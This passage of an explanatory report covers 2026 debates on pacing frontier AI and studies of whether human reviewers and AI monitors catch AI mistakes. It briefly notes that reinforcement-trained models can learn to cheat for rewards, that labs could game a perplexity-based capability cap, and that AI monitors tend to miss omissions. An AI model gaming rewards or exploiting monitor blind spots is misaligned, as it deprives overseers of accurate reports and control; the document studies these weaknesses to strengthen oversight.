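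About 4 per cent of staff across the three companies had signed. Signing was voluntary, so this figure does not show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than staff overall. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously absent.

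Signing this letter was less risky than most public criticism of an employer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Anthropic's high share could mean the company attracts people who worry about AI, or that its staff found it easy to agree with their chief executive.

Other critics suspected the signatories of seeking regulatory capture or of advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory O'Callahan knows is sincere. That is a fair answer to the charge of hype but a weaker one to the worry about capture, because people who sincerely fear AI can still support limits that happen to preserve their employer's lead.

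### The reasons in 70 comments

Seventy of the 1,134 signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir also copied. These comments are the best record of why people signed, but the commenters are not typical of the signatories. Meta staff wrote 14 of the comments (20 per cent), although they made up only about 5 per cent of the list.

Several commenters had watched AI take over parts of their own jobs. Nicholas Joseph, who leads training of Claude's base models at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing results. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, was writing code by hand a year earlier and now gives Claude instructions and lets it run experiments.

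Others feared that safety work would fall behind. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, described safety teams sprinting to prevent new risks every few months, and expected that they would eventually face problems that need more time. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters".

Staff repeatedly raised competition as a concern. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was adding to a race that makes a catastrophe more likely. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said the whole difficulty was that "we can't do this unless everyone does."

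Some staff signed mainly to make their support visible, since a lab that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know that they would. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in every lab, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

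Commenters differed widely on what should happen next. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now, and mentioned jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety. By contrast, Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not consider the current pace dangerous, and Nate Kratzer of Meta expected AI to turn out well but took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted more research on safety, without reducing research overall.

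Some signatories were uneasy even about the idea of pacing. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called it "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" but thought it would be impossible to design well during a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many slowdown proposals put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use, where outsiders could not examine them.

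These employees also disagreed about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could reach an agreement fairly easily, and saw an arms race with China as the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to take up China's stated interest in working together. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported preparing to slow down, but did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going.

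The letter is therefore good evidence that a substantial group inside the labs wants the ability to slow down, but not that the group supports any particular slowdown.

### Refusing a military use altogether

The February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", responded to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist the Pentagon's pressure. They opposed the use of the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight.

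They faced the same problem as the July signatories. If Anthropic refuses and a rival accepts, Anthropic loses the contract and the Pentagon still gets the use it wanted. Even if all the American labs refused, a government might use an open-weight model, though perhaps a weaker one.

Refusing a use is different from supervising it, because no reviewer can make a refused use acceptable. Suppose an agency wants a model to combine phone locations, purchases and messages into a file on every resident of a city. The agency could put a human in the loop by having an analyst check each file before anyone acts on it, and the analyst might notice that a file mixes up two people with the same name. But even if every file were accurate, the agency would still be watching the whole city, and the analyst's checks would make that surveillance more effective.

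The objection to killing without human oversight is different because it is about the lack of supervision. Someone who signed the letter could accept a system that proposes targets if an officer decides on each one. How much this protects anyone depends on how much time the officer has, what they can see and whether they can refuse without being punished. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds would satisfy a rule that requires human approval but would provide little oversight.

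A company has to decide only once to refuse a use, whereas supervision has to work every time. The company must still find out whether its customer respects the refusal, which is hard if the model runs on a closed military network where the company cannot see what people ask it to do.

The February signatories opposed deals that their own employers were reportedly considering, so they probably took a greater personal risk than the July signatories. They were also a small minority of staff, since OpenAI alone had about 10,500 staff on LinkedIn by July and Google is many times larger.

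In February the government was pressing companies to remove limits, but in July lab staff asked it to help create some. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his comment on the July letter "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". He was wary of how any government might use such powerful technology, but thought that governments need to understand what is coming.

### Amodei's September plan and the antitrust suit

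In September, Amodei turned the July request into a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can use current models to learn how a capable system goes wrong, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

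Amodei's plan would start by placing outside evaluators inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee, much as some regulators place supervisors inside banks. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

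In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to Amodei setting the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. In November, ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Amodei could reply that this is why he wants limits that apply to everyone, but the speedup shows how little a call to slow down achieves by itself.

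The plan for companies to coordinate soon faced a legal challenge. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

US competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back what they sell, because customers may then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to delay better chatbots could fall under this restriction even if its purpose is safety. The subscribers face a difficulty because executives who publicly share an opinion have not necessarily agreed to act on it. A written pact with dates would be much easier to challenge.

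Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Setting the limit by law removes most of the difficulty, because companies can obey a law without making a deal with one another.

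### Amodei's November outline for a law

In June, Amodei had proposed regulating frontier AI in the way governments regulate aircraft, with technical tests. On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements, some of which also appear in the congressional proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

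- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model whenever it starts training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
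- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to give them the access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** Labs would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Rules that cover training and internal use are an important change from rules that begin at release, because a lab could keep a model secret for months while using it to help build its successor. A test before release would come too late to affect that work.

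Amodei would let states pass stronger laws in most areas, and would not let a company escape liability merely by complying with federal rules, according to passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that defects can endanger the public. This partly answers Karpf, because officials would set the pace instead of Amodei, though the leading company would still have helped design the rules.

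Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI after taking control of Congress in January, but that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

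The speed limit is the most concrete part of the outline. Amodei is trying to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without people taking part or understanding the process. Labs already use AI for many ordinary research tasks, so a law needs to specify which uses the limit covers. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

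Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. It also delayed the training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

Two analyses estimated the effect of these waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop: Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

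| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, with a 60 to 90-day wait |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, with a 60 to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, with a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because a lab has to wait again with each new model. But Gould and Bostock explain that it stays fairly short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, Lifland's modelling suggests that starting a training run six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

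The analyses rely on the same forecasting model, so any mistakes in it could affect them all, and Lifland stresses that the results are highly uncertain. Still, a delay of about four months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To achieve the longer delay, the agency would probably have to use its power to lengthen the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he believes the driver needs to stop.

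The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a wait but would require labs to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build another. Millions of users could then find its faults, but they would also be exposed to those faults, so the idea depends on good tests before release.

A waiting period might slow the leading lab more than its rivals, which would weaken the charge of self-interest. Anthropic's experiment covers models that advance the frontier of capabilities, so a lab that is catching up might not have to wait under a similar rule. If a law instead compared each new model with the same company's previous one, every lab would wait and the leader would keep its lead.

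### Rivals outside the agreement

An American law would not slow a lab in China, but Amodei thinks the United States has enough control over the technology to take precautions without losing its lead. He had already called for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in July. He would also stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres outside China, and protect model weights from theft. He rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and because he believes careful companies can build it safely.

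Lifland doubts that a national slowdown can be long enough, believing that it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

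Amodei's approach might work with little help from China if learning to control superintelligent AI takes only a year or two. If it takes ten years, chip controls are unlikely to hold off competitors for long enough, and an agreement becomes hard to avoid.

Such an agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Embedded evaluators can do this in labs that let them in, but China's government seems very unlikely to admit American ones soon. Mowshowitz points to MIRI research which found that others can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if a lab reports enough information about them. An inspector could rerun a sample of the calculations and compare the results with the lab's report. This would help expose false reports but would not reveal undeclared data centres.

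### OpenAI's moving limit and Kaplan's objections

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting how far AI gets ahead of people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

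*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) sets out two principles that these staff suggest. Labs would agree on a limit to how smart AI may become relative to people, which they could raise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A lab would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

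Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly a lab moves from one model to the next, but it sets no ceiling. Altman and Brockman propose a ceiling that can rise. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh if labs actually have to prove their safeguards before the ceiling rises. But the ceiling has no effect until someone sets its current level and can stop labs from exceeding it.

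OpenAI suggests setting the level in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would presumably be a minimum perplexity, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before going below it.

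Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a signatory of the July letter, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, two models might predict text equally well while only one can finish a day's programming without help.

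Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A lab could try to make its model worse at predicting text without making it less capable otherwise. Even honest labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. That would be a bad outcome for a safety rule, because a model trained this way can learn to get its rewards by cheating.

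Anthropic, Kaplan's company, competes with OpenAI but would gain little from a rule that its rivals could easily evade. His objections also do not rule out limits based on a better measure. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, which would not require measuring intelligence. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can compare a model's intelligence with a person's, but they would have to lower the cap whenever labs learned to do more research with the same chips.

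## Whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes

Human oversight of AI can protect people only if somebody notices when the AI makes a mistake. Practitioners often assume that somebody will. Researchers have tested this assumption, usually by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many of the errors people find.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer can do this only if four conditions hold:

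- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A worker whose stop button is broken lacks it, and so does one whose objections the organisation always ignores.
- Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Someone with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not work out in time what it means.
- Self-control is being able to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer can lose it if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
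- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to everyone's interests. A racist overseeing university admissions could deliberately overrule the software whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

Reviewers may also have more ordinary reasons for missing mistakes. For example, a personnel manager who must fill posts with the best candidates has a conflict of interest when checking whether the software that ranks them is fair. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act emphasises good controls and clear information, but these do not help if the reviewer is exhausted or has a reason to ignore problems.

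Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Somebody who had no time to understand a warning was therefore not responsible for missing it, even if their name is on the approval. These conditions are useful for testing whether an organisation is using its reviewer as a moral crumple zone. They are less useful for predicting how many mistakes a reviewer will find, because oversight can be more or less effective and the paper leaves open how effective it must be.

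### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions and gives a case or study for each:

| Subject | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
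| Technology | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker in Britain missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Interaction | Automation does not influence people's judgement | Radiologists became much less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed an algorithm's ratings of suspects |
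| Interaction | The person has the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system, and two planes crashed |
| Interaction | The person has the means to override the system | Polish job advisers had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers forbade overrides |
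| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when simple explanations came with wrong advice |
| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a system's faults | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| People | Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
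| People | Overseers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching a show on a phone when the self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| People | Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy |

In several of these cases, a more attentive person would not have been enough. The British advisory group could not have changed the grades however many flaws it found, and the Australian staff were doing what their targets rewarded. The EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its errors.

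The EDPS chose cases to illustrate failure, so they do not show how often oversight fails. Some of the systems also did not use AI. Records of how often people agree with a system do not show the failure rate either. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. The officers may have carefully checked a good system, or they may have accepted whatever it recommended. Telling these apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

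### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty coding agent

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

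Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, or 39 per cent. They missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but their extra effort often could not have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal this, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to notice the mistake in the code or think to test a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

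The researchers traced where participants went wrong:

| Stage | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. They missed the most defects when they relied on generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. But in five tasks, participants had the evidence and misread it.

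Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the evidence is weak, but the pattern resembles what psychologists call "learned carelessness", in which people check less after a system has worked well for a while.

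Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. The feedback may have taught them to check better, or it may have made them suspect a trap, as one participant did. Reviewers at work often never learn which faults they missed.

The 39 per cent is not a general detection rate, because the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and the tasks were short exercises with little at stake. Developers may take more care with their own product. But they may also be less alert, because they see faults much less often than people in an experiment where two-thirds of the tasks contain one.

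### Reviewing tests instead of code

Developers who review an agent's tests instead of its code must be able to recognise a wrong test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten AI-written assertions each, some correct and some incorrect. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of a program's result, such as that a list is in alphabetical order.

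The reviewers recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have caught by guessing between the two possible answers. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Only 10 per cent spotted the error in one plausible assertion, which was wrong when a list contained the same number twice.

AI-written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. With incomplete explanations, programmers were less accurate than with exact ones and more confident than with none. A plain-English summary in an approval request could therefore make reviewers feel better informed without making them better at finding faults.

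More experienced programmers did no better, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. Current models would write fewer wrong assertions, but their remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

### Automation bias in medicine

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, people make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them.

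*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. AI systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this experiment included, and no patient depended on the radiologists' ratings.

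In a smaller study of omission errors, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance.

Training may not prevent this. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the problem.

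Effort partly explains why reviewers leave AI mistakes uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The bias also applies to human advice. In another experiment Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert.

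These findings do not show that doctors generally work worse with AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The evidence of benefit comes from much larger trials than the evidence of harm.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific spot that a doctor can easily inspect, because checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it scored 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody has tested Sánchez's explanation directly. If it is right, an AI agent should probably show its overseer exactly where to look and what evidence to compare.

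### Losing the skill to check

It is hard to see how an overseer can judge the work of an AI that is better at the task. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. An organisation automates a job because the machine does it better, then asks a person to check that the machine is working properly. In a passage the EDPS quotes, Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

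Human reviewers may also get worse at the task after they start using AI. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly in doctors. It followed 19 experienced specialists at four centres in Poland who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before it became part of their routine work, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it in the three months after.

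The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Doctors find more adenomas with AI switched on, and in a separate randomised trial it raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital could therefore get better results with AI while its staff become less able to notice when the AI fails.

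Programmers also report losing skills. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well clinicians perform without AI, though nobody has yet shown that such tests make patients safer. Similar tests would suit a company whose engineers now mostly review code.

### Choosing what to review

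Reviewers also need a manageable workload. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had marked students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most reviewers started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One complained, "You still had to read everything". They partly blamed the task's layout, which looked like ordinary marking and drew them back into old habits.

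The participants then looked for ways to check fewer answers. They suggested starting with answers that had received no points or full points, unusual answers, answers the AI was least confident about, and those of students who had narrowly failed. In their designs for a better interface, two groups left out the button for accepting each mark so that reviewers would not feel obliged to check every one. Some also considered checking the easiest or most fun answers, which would make the job more pleasant but could miss most of the mistakes.

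The workshops did not measure how many marking errors anyone found, so they cannot show whether checking a selection works better. That depends on the share of faults that are in the work people review (s) and the share of those that the reviewers detect (d). Out of F faults, the reviewers find F × s × d and miss F(1 − sd).

In an invented example, the online shop's coding agent makes 500 changes in a month, and 30 of them contain a fault. An engineer has time either to skim every change for one minute or to study 100 of them for five minutes each. The engineer finds 40 per cent of the faults in the changes they skim and 80 per cent of the faults in those they study.

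| Method | s | d | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 500 changes | 1 | 0.4 | 12 | 18 |
| Study the 100 that look riskiest | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Study 100 chosen at random | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 25.2 |

Carefully reviewing a fifth of the work catches more faults than skimming all of it only if the engineer can predict where the faults are. If careful review finds 80 per cent of the faults in the changes it covers, and skimming finds 40 per cent of all faults, the selected changes must contain more than half the faults for careful review to catch more. If skimming found only 20 per cent, they would need to contain more than a quarter.

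The calculation gives every fault the same weight. Deleting one table of orders can do more damage than misaligning 20 buttons, so the shop should review every change it cannot undo, however safe it looks.

The shop also doesn't know s in advance, and it is hard to measure. In the example, the 400 unselected changes contain 9 faults. If the engineer also studied 40 of those changes at random, the sample would contain no faults almost four times out of ten, and the selection would seem perfect. To measure s, the shop would need to combine samples from many months.

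The EDPS also objects to sampling because reviewers usually examine the sample after the decisions have taken effect, and because people whose cases aren't in the sample get no protection from errors. These objections are stronger for decisions on welfare payments than for code that a software team can test and undo.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Another reply to the evidence on human reviewers is that an AI monitor could read everything an agent does and flag whatever looks wrong, while a person decides whether to stop the agent. The monitor could examine all 500 changes closely. Sumner already used copies of Claude to review most of the code in the Bun rewrite.

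In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. A company would therefore do better with several different AI monitors than with one.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This could be a serious weakness in a monitor, because an agent's mistakes can also be omissions. For example, the shop's agent might write a new checkout that no longer records refunds. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored 100.

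AI reviewers, like human ones, find more mistakes when they check more closely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that checked AI-written briefs by looking up lines in companies' statements. The model caught none of the planted faults with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. With only one lookup, it picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance would. AI may therefore be useful both for reviewing work and for choosing what people should review.

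The counterargument is that the monitor also needs checking. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

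An unreliable monitor can also make the person using it worse at finding faults, as with the breast-screening readers who found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. A person who looks only at what the monitor flags has what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because they have the authority to stop an agent, but lacks epistemic access, because they have no way of knowing about the faults the monitor missed.

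Testing an AI monitor with known faults is better than adding another AI system to check it, because the second system would raise the same question. Airport security tests human screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this method for keeping overseers alert, and it could also measure how much an AI monitor catches and how people respond when it misses something.

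Planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of, so people would still need to check some of the work that the monitor had passed. Even so, AI monitors seem likely to find more faults than people working alone, provided that someone keeps measuring what the monitors miss. That person must be able to recognise a fault without the AI's help.

### What a human final decision secures

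On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform.

Accounts of what caused the Minab strike differ. Torpey cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Earlier reports had pointed to outdated targeting data. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that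 Maven recommended the school as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a human made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such systems largely worked as programmed but that people may be unable to keep up with them.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Software that works as programmed can recommend striking a school if its data is outdated, and a person can then approve the strike. If Petraeus is right, having a human in the loop did not prevent the deaths, but it gave somebody a chance to refuse and lets investigators ask who approved the strike and why.

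That person may have had little time. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending an hour on each in that time would have taken about 42 people working around the clock. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But more time would not have helped an officer who saw only the same outdated data as the software. The officer would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the site.

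US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI system that checks each target against newer information could catch an outdated record before an officer has to decide, but one that relies on the same record would probably confirm the mistake and make the officer more confident in it.

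## Whether company governance holds when it slows work

A reviewer who finds a serious fault in an AI system can protect people only if the company will wait for a fix. Waiting costs money, and practitioners disagree about whether companies will do it without outside pressure. Supporters of internal governance think companies have good reason to follow their own controls, because accidents are expensive and embarrassing. Supporters of outside rules expect companies to drop those controls when keeping them would mean missing a deadline or falling behind a rival.

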